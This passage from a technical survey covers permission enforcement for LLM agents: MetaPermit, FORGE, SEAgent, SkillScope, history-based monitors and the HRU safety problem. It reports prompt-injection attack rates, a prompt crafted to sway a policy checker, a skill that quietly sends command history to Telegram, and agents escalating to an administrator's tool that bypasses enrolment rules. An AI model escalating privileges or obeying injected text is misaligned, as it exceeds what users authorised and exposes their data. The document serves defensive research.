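| **Does the user want an action?** | true, false | true |
| **Is the user's goal clear?** | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear |
| **Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?** | high risk, low risk | high risk |
| **Does the tool serve the goal?** | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct |
| **Does the request justify the arguments?** | aligned, misaligned | misaligned |

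Alice's task includes sending mail, so the tool passes, but her request doesn't justify this recipient. MetaPermit uses a first-applicable strategy, in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome, and it denies the call if no rule applies. It denies this call because the arguments don't match Alice's request, and it gives Planner an explanation it can use to correct the call. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so text in the Q3 report can't affect those answers.

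Ma's team ran 7,545 attack cases per model on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, and some require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. The results for two models were:

| Measure | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit | MiniMax-M2.7, no defence | MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks that succeeded** | 26.49% | 0% | 2.85% | 0.08% |
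| **User tasks completed, all suites** | 62.37% | 50.13% | 62.77% | 53.92% |
| **AgentDyn, shopping** | 45.11% | 9.33% | 31.44% | 16.67% |
| **AgentDyn, daily life** | 61.00% | 14.80% | 54.80% | 35.60% |
| **AgentDyn, GitHub** | 69.11% | 19.22% | 54.45% | 29.67% |

The 0.08% is six cases in which the benchmark found the attacker's text in the model's reasoning, although no injected call ran. MetaPermit lost little useful work on AgentDojo but much more on AgentDyn. Its rule about arguments is a likely cause, since a legitimate argument may come from a document instead of the user's request. CaMeL and IPIGuard, two earlier defences in the same tests, completed even fewer AgentDyn tasks.

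The fixed rules give the same verdict whenever the five answers are the same, but the answers vary. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the queries. MetaPermit's final verdict stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% for a model that gave the verdict directly. For most queries, MetaPermit still allowed the call in some runs and denied it in others.

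In another test, the team gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls along with a prompt that revealed its rules and told the model which answers to give. The prompt changed the risk answer in 16.8% of cases, but MetaPermit allowed none of the calls. That is encouraging, but a true failure rate of around 3% could still produce zero failures in 95 calls, and an attacker could try many prompts.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

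A policy may permit several tools that could do the same job, and the agent then decides how much power to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to an ordinary tool always failed with a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call to the same tool worked. The agent had five turns. The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

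In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The model tried the normal enrolment tool and got a temporary error. It then used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it could have retried the first tool or used one of two other ordinary tools.

Six of the eleven models were over-privileged in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 55.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Tool errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two. The over-privilege rates therefore apply to agents working with unreliable tools, and would probably be lower if the ordinary tools worked the first time.

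Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably lower its over-privileged rate. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The enrolment request was harmless, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to change how it handles that one.

Yang and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. It reduced over-privileged choices, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models to avoid these choices worked better. The models first learned from examples that compared the tools' permissions, then trained in a simulator that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early escalation. This lowered the rate of over-privileged choices to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B and 18.93% for a reasoning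 version of Qwen3-4B, with little loss on general tests. The simulator used the same pattern of errors as the benchmark, so agents may improve less when real services fail in other ways.

Even the best of these trained models escalated unnecessarily in nearly a fifth of scenarios. If the grant excludes the administrator's tool, the enforcement point blocks any call the model makes to it.

### Skills that do more than the user asked

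Agents increasingly use skills, which are packages of written instructions and code for carrying out a procedure. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to record periods of concentrated work and display them in a chart. When a user asks for the chart, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and the user's command history for transmission.

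Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report elsewhere is appropriate if the user asked to share it, but not if the user only wanted to see it. For a skill σ, a request p and an action a, Wu and colleagues use the following test:

```
OverPriv(a, p)  =  a is a sensitive type of action, and
                   (p does not authorise a, or σ can complete p without a)
```

SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph, uses the graph to generate tasks, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. An action is unnecessary if the result still satisfies the request without it. This test alone would miss an unnecessarily intrusive plan. For example, the hosted chart would fail without its upload, so SkillScope would have to catch the upload by determining that Alice hadn't authorised it.

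SkillScope checked 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or about 10%. On 200 skills that people had labelled, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. Half of those 200 skills were over-privileged, a much higher share than SkillScope found in the marketplaces, so false alarms are probably more common among the 6,590 than among the skills it flagged in the test. SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that sensitive steps run only when the task needs them. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56% and preserved every legitimate task in the test.

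### Asking the user

When a system can't determine whether a task needs a permission, it can ask the user for approval. Zhu and colleagues describe when current products do this. Claude asks before every call to a tool server that the user has added, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks only about high-risk operations. Connectors for services such as Gmail ask once, when the user first links an account. Custom agents may not ask at all, which leaves their builders to configure the permissions.

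A useful request specifies what permission the approval would add. Alice needs to know the document and the recipient to make her decision, so "Allow Planner to send version 3 of the Q3 summary to bo@partner.example?" is more useful than "Allow Planner to use mail?" Zhou and Zhang add that the request should state whether a less intrusive alternative exists, such as putting the summary in a folder Bo can already open. The system should also record exactly what Alice approved, so that later checks enforce the same limits. In SUDP, a design Zhou and Zhang describe, each approval is tied to a standard description of the operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation.

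Asking before every call interrupts the user constantly, which Zhu and colleagues say often leads to decision fatigue. Their evidence about users comes from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, in which MiniScope requested confirmation for 18 to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The simulation estimates how often people would see a prompt, but not how carefully they would read it or how soon they would start approving by habit. These omissions matter because MiniScope's threat model assumes that users make legitimate decisions about permissions.

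Systems can request approval less often by reusing earlier approvals. One decision by Alice may require several tool calls, such as attaching the summary, addressing the message and sending it. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping these calls into one request and keeping the approval valid while its conditions hold. The system would request approval again only if a call went beyond the approval or if its scope was unclear, much as Progent requests approval only for changes that expand a policy. If sending fails, Planner could retry version 3 under the same approval, but it would need a new one to add a recipient or send a version that includes salaries.

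## Whether a permission can ever leak

Before Alice approves Planner's request to read the salary column, she might want to know who else could end up with that permission. A check only determines whether Reader may read the salaries under the current policy. Determining whether Reader could ever obtain the permission is called the safety problem, and the answer depends on every sequence of delegations, approvals and new agents that the system's rules allow. Cedar's solver doesn't solve this problem because it analyses fixed policies. The overlay's human-root theorem doesn't either, because it concerns the tuples in a graph at one moment, not those that agents may add later.

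### Commands that change the matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) posed the problem for a version of Lampson's access matrix. The matrix has a column for each principal as well as for each file, so one principal can hold permissions on another. The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. Each command checks for certain permissions and, if all are present, carries out a short series of operations. An operation can add or delete a permission, or create or destroy a principal or an object. Commands have no loops, can't call one another, and can't test whether a permission is absent.

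Two commands are enough for simple delegation between agents:

```
command create_agent(a, b)
    create principal b
    enter control into (a, b)

command pass_read(a, b, file)
    if   control in (a, b)  and  read in (a, file)
    then enter read into (b, file)
```

If Planner may read the staff table, it can create an agent and pass the permission on, and the new agent can do the same.

A command leaks a permission if it adds the permission to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for that permission if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. Leaks are often harmless, because any system that supports sharing has them. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest a hypothetical test in which Alice adds the permission to Planner's row, then removes herself from the matrix, along with anyone else she trusts not to pass the permission on. If the permission can still leak,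 someone she doesn't trust can spread it.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found this definition too broad because, under it, a system is unsafe if a principal merely loses a permission and gets it back. They propose comparing later matrices with the starting one to determine whether a permission can newly appear anywhere, on a particular object, or for a particular principal and object. The last version fits Alice's question about Reader and the staff table. All three versions are undecidable, which means no program can answer correctly for every list of commands and every starting matrix.

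### How a matrix can imitate a computer

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple, idealised computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and a current state. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table specifies what to write, which way to move the head, and which state comes next. Turing machines can perform any calculation that an ordinary computer can. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will eventually reach a given final state.

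Harrison and colleagues turn any such machine into a list of commands. Each tape cell becomes a principal, and an `own` permission from each principal to the next keeps them in order. A principal's permissions on itself record the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The last principal also has the permission `end`. For example, this matrix represents a tape with the symbols 1, 0, 0, 1, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q:

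| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1 | own | – | – |
| **s2** | – | 0, q | own | – |
| **s3** | – | – | 0 | own |
| **s4** | – | – | – | 1, end |

Suppose the machine's table has the rule "in state q, on a 0, write 1, move left and switch to state p". The corresponding command is:

```
command q_on_0(s, t)
    if   own in (s, t)  and  q in (t, t)  and  0 in (t, t)
    then delete q from (t, t)
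         delete 0 from (t, t)
         enter p into (s, s)
         enter 1 into (t, t)
```

Running it on s1 and s2 gives s1 the permissions 1 and p on itself and leaves s2 with 1. A move to the right works the same way unless the head is already at the last principal. In that case, a separate command creates another principal, gives it a blank symbol and the `end` permission, and links it to the previous one. The matrix can therefore grow as the machine uses more tape.

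Only one principal has a state at any time, so at most one command can run, and the matrix follows the machine step by step. The permission named after the final state appears exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that solved the safety problem could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The same method gives a stronger result. Some Turing machines can imitate all others, so there is a fixed list of commands for which no program can correctly decide, for every starting matrix, whether a permission can leak. A program can find any leak that exists by trying longer and longer sequences of commands, but if the system is safe, the search may never end.

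### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The problem becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command can then create an agent but can't also give anyone a permission on it, so all new agents start out alike, and one can stand in for all of them. This limits how many commands a program has to consider. With g kinds of permission, S principals and O objects (including the principals), the shortest sequence that leads to a leak has at most

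```
g × (S + 1) × (O + 1) + 1
```

commands. For Alice, Planner, Reader, three files and three kinds of permission, the limit is 3 × 4 × 7 + 1 = 85. The original proof ignored deletions, which Tripunitara and Li showed was a mistake under the 1976 definition, but it is correct if later matrices are compared with the starting one.

For a fixed list of commands, a program can decide safety in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. If the commands are also part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The restriction is also too strict for most real systems. It excludes `create_agent`, which has to create an agent and record who controls it in one step.

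Forbidding creation also makes the problem decidable, because the number of possible matrices is then finite. That number can still be huge. In the example, three principals, six objects and three kinds of permission give 54 yes-or-no entries and about 18 quadrillion possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

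Forbidding deletion, by contrast, does not make safety decidable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides based partly on a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo.

### Take and grant

O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a program can decide in linear time. This is the take-grant model, in which every principal follows the same rules:

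- If a has `take` on b, then a may copy any permission b has.
- If a has `grant` on b, then a may give b any permission a has.
- Anyone may create a principal or object and hold any permissions on it.
- Anyone may give up a permission.

Suppose Planner may read the staff table and has `take` on Reader. Planner can copy Reader's permissions, but it seems unable to give Reader anything. If both agents cooperate, however, they can get round this:

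1. Reader creates an agent called Box, with `take` and `grant` on it.
2. Planner takes Reader's `grant` permission on Box.
3. Planner grants Box permission to read the staff table.
4. Reader takes that permission from Box.

The direction of the link between the two agents therefore doesn't matter. If every node in the graph is a principal, Reader can obtain the permission exactly when a chain of `take` and `grant` links, pointing in any direction, connects Reader to a principal that has it. A program can check this by following each link once. Files can't act, so the test is more complicated when a chain passes through them, but it still takes linear time.

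Take-grant allows unlimited creation, so creation alone doesn't make the safety problem undecidable. The difference is that its rules are few and uniform, while Harrison and colleagues let a system's designer make any command depend on any combination of permissions. The take-grant test also assumes that everyone on the chain cooperates. That is sensible for agents, which may follow injected instructions, though it may seem pessimistic for people.

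### Roles and attributes that administrators assign

In a role-based system, the safety problem becomes whether someone could ever obtain a particular role. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, by Armando and Ranise (2010), includes an example in which managers may appoint only full-time engineers as project leaders. But the human resources department may make anyone full-time, so a part-time engineer can become a project leader in two steps. Neither assignment breaks the rules, and the administrators may not know about each other's decisions.

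Many earlier analyses required a known number of users and roles, so a company had to repeat them whenever it hired people or added roles. Armando and Ranise give a procedure that works when both numbers are finite but unknown, provided that rules use conditions such as "doesn't have this role" only in restricted ways.

*Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy*, by Gupta and Sandhu (2021), addresses the same problem for attributes, which users can receive directly or inherit from groups. In one of its examples, an administrator may give someone access to room 1.02 only if that person is a graduate student and doesn't have access to room 2.01. Graduate status comes only from membership of a group, and that group inherits any access to room 2.01 that a second group has. A student can still get access to both rooms by joining the first group and receiving access to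 room 1.02 before an administrator gives the second group access to room 2.01. The student then inherits access to room 2.01 and keeps access to room 1.02, because the rule is checked only when access is granted.

Gupta and Sandhu prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete in their model and give polynomial-time algorithms for some restricted cases. They also cite a result by Stoller and colleagues that the problem is undecidable when roles have parameters that can take infinitely many values. A role such as "reviewer of document d" could fall into this class if the number of documents is unlimited.

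### Planner, Reader and the agents they create

Harrison and colleagues wrote about operating systems, so applying their theorem to agents requires a further inference. Agents can be principals, starting a sub-agent can be a creation command, and delegation can add a permission. A platform that allows arbitrary rules of this kind could reproduce the tape construction with a chain of agents that starts with Planner and Reader. No program could therefore analyse every possible policy on that platform, though the company's actual policy may still be feasible to analyse.

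The difficulty depends on how creation, onward delegation and conditions combine:

| Rules for agents | Finding out whether Reader could obtain a permission | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed agents, permissions only added** | polynomial time for a given list of commands | inference: apply the commands until nothing changes |
| **Fixed agents, permissions added and removed** | PSPACE-complete | Harrison and colleagues |
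| **New agents, take-grant rules** | linear time | Jones, Lipton and Snyder |
| **New agents, any conditional rules** | undecidable | Harrison and colleagues |

With only `create_agent` and `pass_read`, Planner can pass a permission to Reader only along a chain of control, which a program can easily search for. Suppose the company adds the conditions that Reader may receive the staff table only after Editor has cleared it, and that Editor may clear only agents that hold a review permission, which Editor then removes. A program checking for leaks now has to consider the order in which agents gain and lose permissions. If agents can also create others that take part in these rules, the number of possible situations is unlimited.

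A limit on delegation depth doesn't solve this by itself, because Planner could create all the agents in the tape construction directly, and other commands could link each one to the next. Every agent would then be only one step below Planner, but the tape could still grow forever. The platform also has to limit how many agents can exist. If each agent can have at most three sub-agents and the depth limit is two, Planner's tree contains at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. The problem is then decidable, as it is for a fixed set of agents, though deciding it may be slow. These conclusions follow from the 1976 construction and don't depend on anything specific to language models.

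Types can help without limiting the number of agents. A company could let a coordinator create reviewers and a reviewer create translators, but not let translators create anything. Gupta and Sandhu credit Sandhu's Schematic Protection Model with introducing permanent types for principals. His later typed access matrix, from 1992, makes safety decidable if the system never removes anything and no principal can help create, even indirectly, another of its own type. The second condition is stricter than a depth limit, since it would prevent one translator from helping to create another. This result applies to agents only if the platform enforces types and doesn't let an agent change its own.

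Another option is to let only people create agents, as in the system described in *Right to History* (2026). The system's kernel rejects any attempt by an agent to create another, so the set of agents stays fixed until a person adds one. An agent can pass authority to another existing agent, but only a subset of what it has left. The fixed set makes permissions easier to analyse, but Planner would have to wait for a person to create Reader.

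### What the theorem doesn't rule out

Individual checks remain computable. The enforcement point can determine from the current policy alone whether Reader may open the staff table now, and a program can easily determine whether a given command would leak a permission from a given matrix. The undecidable question is whether any possible sequence of future commands would leak one.

It may also be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this with programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can choose from a large class of grammars that a program can verify as unambiguous.

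*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which agents can create other agents and write their own tools. A proof written in Lean shows that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, that the original agent's grant bounds those of all its descendants, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. If Planner's grant excludes the salary column, none of its descendants can gain access to it through delegation. The proof covers only records that agents can write, and a person may later give a descendant more authority. It also doesn't cover forgery of the tokens that carry permissions, which the build process prevents agents from doing. The bound doesn't show which descendants could obtain a permission that Planner has.

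For that narrower question, a conservative test can sometimes prove that a permission can't leak without checking every sequence of commands. One method is to ignore all deletions and let a single imaginary agent stand in for every agent that might be created, collecting all the permissions any of them could receive. A program then applies the commands until they add no new permissions. Because commands test only for the presence of permissions, these simplifications can produce false alarms but can't hide a real leak.

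Suppose Planner may read the staff table, Editor controls Reader, and no other agent controls Reader or Editor. With the two commands above, the imaginary agent can obtain permission to read the table from Planner, but it never gains control of Reader or Editor. Reader therefore can't obtain the permission, however many agents Planner creates. This argument extends the merging step that Harrison and colleagues used for single-operation commands, and it needs no limit on agent creation. The method can raise false alarms, because it may combine permissions that no single agent could hold together.

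*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about a different problem, whether an agent will ever run a program that behaves dangerously. The paper constructs an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one finishes, which is undecidable in general. With finite limits on memory and running time, the problem is PSPACE-complete. But a proof that Planner can't obtain permission to read the salaries doesn't depend on predicting which programs it runs, as long as the enforcement point intercepts every access.

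### Guarantees that survive later rules

The safety problem assumes a known list of commands. In practice, administrators also write new rules, and they may want guarantees before they have finished the policy. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, by Gheorghiu (2026), defines a robust property as one that holds however anyone extends the policy. For example, the company could have these rules:

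```
reviewer(x)  and  wrote(x, d)            gives  conflicted(x, d)
conflicted(x, d)  and  approves(x, d)    gives  violation(x, d)
```

If Reader is a reviewer, the policy guarantees that writing the draft would give it a conflict of interest. To verify this, a program temporarily adds the fact that Reader wrote the draft and tries to derive the conflict. The derivation stays valid whatever rules the company adds, so nobody has to repeat the check.

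The framework can also represent pending decisions. In Gheorghiu's example, one of three people will chair a conference, and the organisers want to verify a rule about conflicts of interest before they choose. They check that the required conclusion follows for each candidate. If a fourth person becomes a candidate, they need to check only that person.

Prohibitions are harder, because a later rule could permit something that the policy doesn't currently permit. Gheorghiu therefore defines "not φ" to mean that adding φ would corrupt the policy, making every statement derivable. The two rules above don't guarantee this. If someone adds the fact that Reader approves its own draft, a violation becomes derivable, but the policy still permits some other actions and forbids others. The company would need another rule under which a violation corrupts the policy.

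One of Gheorghiu's examples appears to overlook this difficulty. A rule allows a review to be delegated only to someone without a conflict, and Gheorghiu concludes that every extension containing a delegation also guarantees that there is no conflict. But an extension could add the delegation directly, without using the rule. For agents, this is like the relations writer accepting a delegation tuple that it should have rejected.

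Gheorghiu proves that a property is robust exactly when a search over the policy's rules can find a proof, so a claim about infinitely many extensions can be checked as an ordinary logic-programming task. Gheorghiu calls the procedure decidable, but this theorem doesn't establish that the search will always stop when no proof exists. The method also assumes that nobody removes a rule. Alice's grant to Planner ends at noon, so a guarantee that depends on it would need to be checked again then.

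## Permissions that depend on earlier actions

Alice's limit of $100 has so far applied to each purchase separately. If she meant it as a limit for the whole task, checking each call by itself can't enforce it, because Planner could buy two data sets at $80 each and pass the check both times. She might also want Planner to send the summary only after Reader has reviewed it, and never to combine the staff table with purchased data. In a study of coding projects, Zhang and colleagues found that rules like these are common, and that over 40% of the projects also had nested or conditional rules.

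A history-based policy takes earlier actions into account. If h is the list of actions so far and a is the proposed action, then

```
ordinary policy:       the decision depends on a
history-based policy:  the decision depends on h and a
```

The monitor, the component that observes actions and applies the policy, rarely has to keep all of h. It needs only a summary, its state, that is enough to decide on the next action:

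| Rule | State | What the monitor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend at most $100 in all** | the total spent so far, s | a purchase at price p if s + p > 100 |
| **Send only after review** | whether the current draft has passed review | sending a draft that hasn't |
| **Never combine the two sources** | which source Planner has opened | opening the other one |

*Tether* (2026) is a policy language built inside Lean. Each of its rules matches a type of action and tests a condition on the current state.

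The rule about sources is stricter than Alice asked for, since Planner might open both sources without combining information from them. But a monitor outside the model can't determine what the model combines, so the safe choice is to refuse the second source.

### Security automata

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave such monitors a general form, the security automaton. It consists of states, one of them the starting state, and arrows labelled with actions. When a program proposes an action, the automaton follows the matching arrow from its current state. If there is no matching arrow, the monitor halts the program before the action runs. Two states are enough for "send only after review":

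```
                   review passes
start --> UNREVIEWED ----------> REVIEWED
                     <----------
                        edit

UNREVIEWED:  "edit" stays here; "send" has no arrow
REVIEWED:    "send" stays here
```

Suppose Planner writes the summary, Reader approves it, and Planner then changes a figure. The edit returns the automaton to UNREVIEWED, so Planner can't send the summary until Reader approves the new version. Monitors for agents usually block a forbidden action but let the agent continue, so Planner can ask for another review.

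The arrow back to UNREVIEWED is easy to forget. Zhang and colleagues' formula for committing code requires only that the tests passed at some earlier point, so an agent could run the tests, change the code and commit the untested change.

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement whose violation occurs at a definite step and can't be repaired by anything later. (This is unrelated to the safety problem, which concerns whether permissions can leak.) The monitor has to act on the steps so far, so when it halts a run before the next step, it does so regardless of what would have followed. "Never send an unreviewed draft" is a safety property, because the first such message breaks the rule for good. "Bo eventually receives the summary" is not, because any unfinished run might still deliver it. The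 monitor also can't enforce requirements that compare several runs, since it observes only one.

The result is only an upper limit on what halting can enforce, because halting can't enforce every safety property. For example, if Bo must have the summary by noon, the violation can be detected at noon, but stopping Planner doesn't deliver the summary.

Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, known as edit automata, can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties. Suppose every purchase must have an entry in the company's expense record. A purchase without an entry isn't yet a permanent violation, because Planner may add the entry next. A halting monitor must either allow the purchase and risk Planner stopping before it adds the entry, or refuse the purchase and block runs that would have complied. A monitor that can suppress actions holds the purchase back until Planner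 submits the entry, then carries out both, while one that can insert actions writes the entry itself.

Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. If the entry needs an invoice number, Planner can't write it before the purchase. Someone also has to grant the monitor permission for the actions it inserts.

### One purchase, two buyers

Alice asked for one data set. Suppose Planner delegates the purchase to two agents, Buyer 1 and Buyer 2, and permits each to buy one data set for at most $100. Neither grant exceeds Planner's, so attenuation holds. Each buyer buys a suitable data set within its own limit, so Alice ends up with two. Zhou and Zhang use this example to show that an agent with a valid credential may no longer be authorised to act, because another agent may already have used up the task's limit.

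A shared count of remaining purchases helps only if checking it and reducing it form a single step that nothing can interrupt:

| Order of events | Separate check and update | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Buyer 1 reads "1 left" | Buyer 1 reserves the purchase, leaving 0 |
| **2** | Buyer 2 reads "1 left" | Buyer 2 tries to reserve, and the system refuses |
| **3** | Buyer 1 buys and writes "0 left" | Buyer 1 buys |
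| **4** | Buyer 2 buys and writes "0 left" | – |

The reservation comes before the purchase. If the purchase definitely fails, the system releases the reservation and Buyer 2 can try. The same method works for money if each buyer reserves the price.

Another option is to divide the budget in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, handing work to another agent removes its allowance from the parent's, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance by giving another agent less than nothing. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total use stays within the original budget if every agent satisfies

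```
the agent's own cost + the sum of its sub-agents' budgets  ≤  the agent's budget
```

Retries draw on the same budget. Before any model runs, a program can check how the plan allocates budgets. Dividing a budget among agents removes the need for a shared count of spending, but it can leave each agent with too little for a purchase that the whole budget would cover. If Planner gives two buyers $50 each, neither can buy the $80 data set.

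### Retries by an agent that changes its plan

If Buyer 1 places an order and the connection times out, the seller may have completed the purchase or may never have received the order. If Buyer 1 orders again, it may buy a second data set. Distributed systems usually handle this by sending the same identifier with each attempt. When the seller's software receives the same identifier twice, it doesn't carry out the order again.

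This method assumes that a retry repeats the original request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after the timeout, then change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. If the identifier changes with the request, the seller cannot recognise the duplicate. A different seller would have no record of the first order.

The identifier therefore has to belong to the purchase Alice approved, and trusted software has to store it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a ledger with one lasting record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. A repeated request returns the existing record and grants no new allowance, even if it comes from another agent or session. However, an order for a different data set may count as a different action, depending on how the ledger identifies actions. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) instead gives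 each step of a task an allowance of model tokens. Each step receives its ordinary allowance at most once, so retries, restarts and new plans can't renew it.

The reservation can provide the same protection for Alice's purchase. While the outcome of the first order is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the system refuses any other purchase, whatever its arguments. The system releases the reservation only after the seller confirms that the order failed. This can leave Planner waiting because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a service may block duplicate orders without reporting whether the first one succeeded.

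### Between the check and the action

A permission can be valid when the enforcement point checks it but invalid by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the monitor confirms that Reader has approved the summary, but someone edits the file before the mail tool attaches it. Bo then receives unreviewed text even though the check was correct.

Binding an approval to exact details narrows this gap. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which an approval works only once, and only for a particular action, resource and set of arguments. Software checks this by comparing hashes of these details, which differ if any detail changes. If the argument is only a file name, though, editing the file doesn't change the hash, so the hash should also cover the file's contents. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the exact object before the decision and verifies at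 the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

Some monitors check only at intervals. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes one that counts the unauthorised actions it detects, never lowers the count, and halts the agent when the count reaches B. If the agent can take at most m actions between checks, the count can't exceed B + m − 1, however long the agent runs. With B = 3 and m = 5, up to seven unauthorised actions could take effect.

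Revocation has a similar limit. If Alice withdraws permission to buy while an order is under way, the effect depends on how far the order has progressed:

| State of the order | What revocation can still do |
|---|---|
| **Queued** | stop the order, if the system checks the grant again before submitting it |
| **Submitted** | prevent a retry, but only the seller can cancel the order |
| **Outcome unknown** | prevent a retry, while the order still counts as a possible purchase |
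| **Completed** | prevent further orders, but not undo this one |

Deleting a delegation from the relationship graph affects only later permission checks, so it doesn't cancel an order that a seller has already received. The system also needs to record which version of the grant authorised each pending request. A seller may accept a return, but an email can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, so the system should make the last check on a disclosure as close as possible to the moment of sending.

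### What monitors for agents observe

Monitors for agents differ in how much of the history they record. Muruaga's system records, in order, the types of action that agents take in a session. Its policy lists pairs of types that must not both occur, such as reading confidential data and sending an external message. It also lists longer sequences to cover attacks with steps in between, such as reading a document, writing it elsewhere and sending it through an internal channel.

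Muruaga proves that agents can't produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair. Once one action in a pair is on record, the monitor refuses the other. The monitor must check actions one at a time, because otherwise two actions proposed by different agents at the same moment could both pass. The list of pairs must also stay fixed during the session. The proof has not yet been machine-checked.

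Each session also has limits on delegation depth, cumulative potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. When an agent creates a sub-agent, everything the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's limits. Muruaga proves that the resources a sub-agent can reach within the damage limit never exceed those its parent can reach. But the proof covers only a sub-agent's relation to its parent, not to other sub-agents, so preventing the double purchase still depends on a shared count.

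Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, record how information passes between participants. Their monitor, SEAgent, builds a graph of users, agents, tools and document databases, and adds an arrow for each message, tool call or result. Policies describe forbidden paths. In simplified form, one of them is:

```
deny   tool A -> * -> send_email
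when   A returns personal data  and  A is highly sensitive
```

The `*` stands for whatever lies between the two tools. If the tool that reads the staff table has both labels, Planner can't email anyone after using it, even to report headcounts. The labels are fixed in advance, so they can't reflect what a particular call returned. SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy, whereas fail-safe defaults would deny it.

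SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory after each round, which lasts from a user's request until the agents stop calling tools. Otherwise, a web search for one request could block an unrelated action in the next. A language model selects any earlier material the new request needs, and SEAgent restores that material's arrows in the graph. A limit on total spending would need a separate record that isn't cleared between rounds.

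Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record individual events. In the graph that their monitor, FORGE, maintains, every message, tool call and result is a node, with arrows from the events that may have influenced it. Policies are written in Datalog. The review rule could be:

```
Deny(a)        :-  SendsDraft(a, v), not Reviewed(a, v).
Reviewed(a, v) :-  DependsOn(a, r), ReviewPassed(r, v).
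```

The sign `:-` means "if", commas mean "and", and v is a version of the draft. The rules allow a version to be sent only if a successful review of that version is among the events that led to the message. A rule over FORGE's graph can require that an approval influenced the action, whereas in an ordinary log, an approval that another agent obtained may only have come earlier. FORGE draws the graph's arrows cautiously, treating each model output as depending on every message the model received.

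FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, as long as it intercepts every relevant action and records events and their links accurately. An agent that opens a raw network connection can bypass it. If an operation starts several tasks internally, a check may also run before all their events are in the graph. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so the policy author must handle timestamps explicitly to set a limit such as "three messages an hour".

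### Test results

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, but their tests used different agents and attacks, so the figures don't rank them:

| Monitor | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on users' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FORGE** | 14.1% | 0.9% | completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5% without attacks |
| **SEAgent** | 39.14% | 0% | not measured on AgentDojo |
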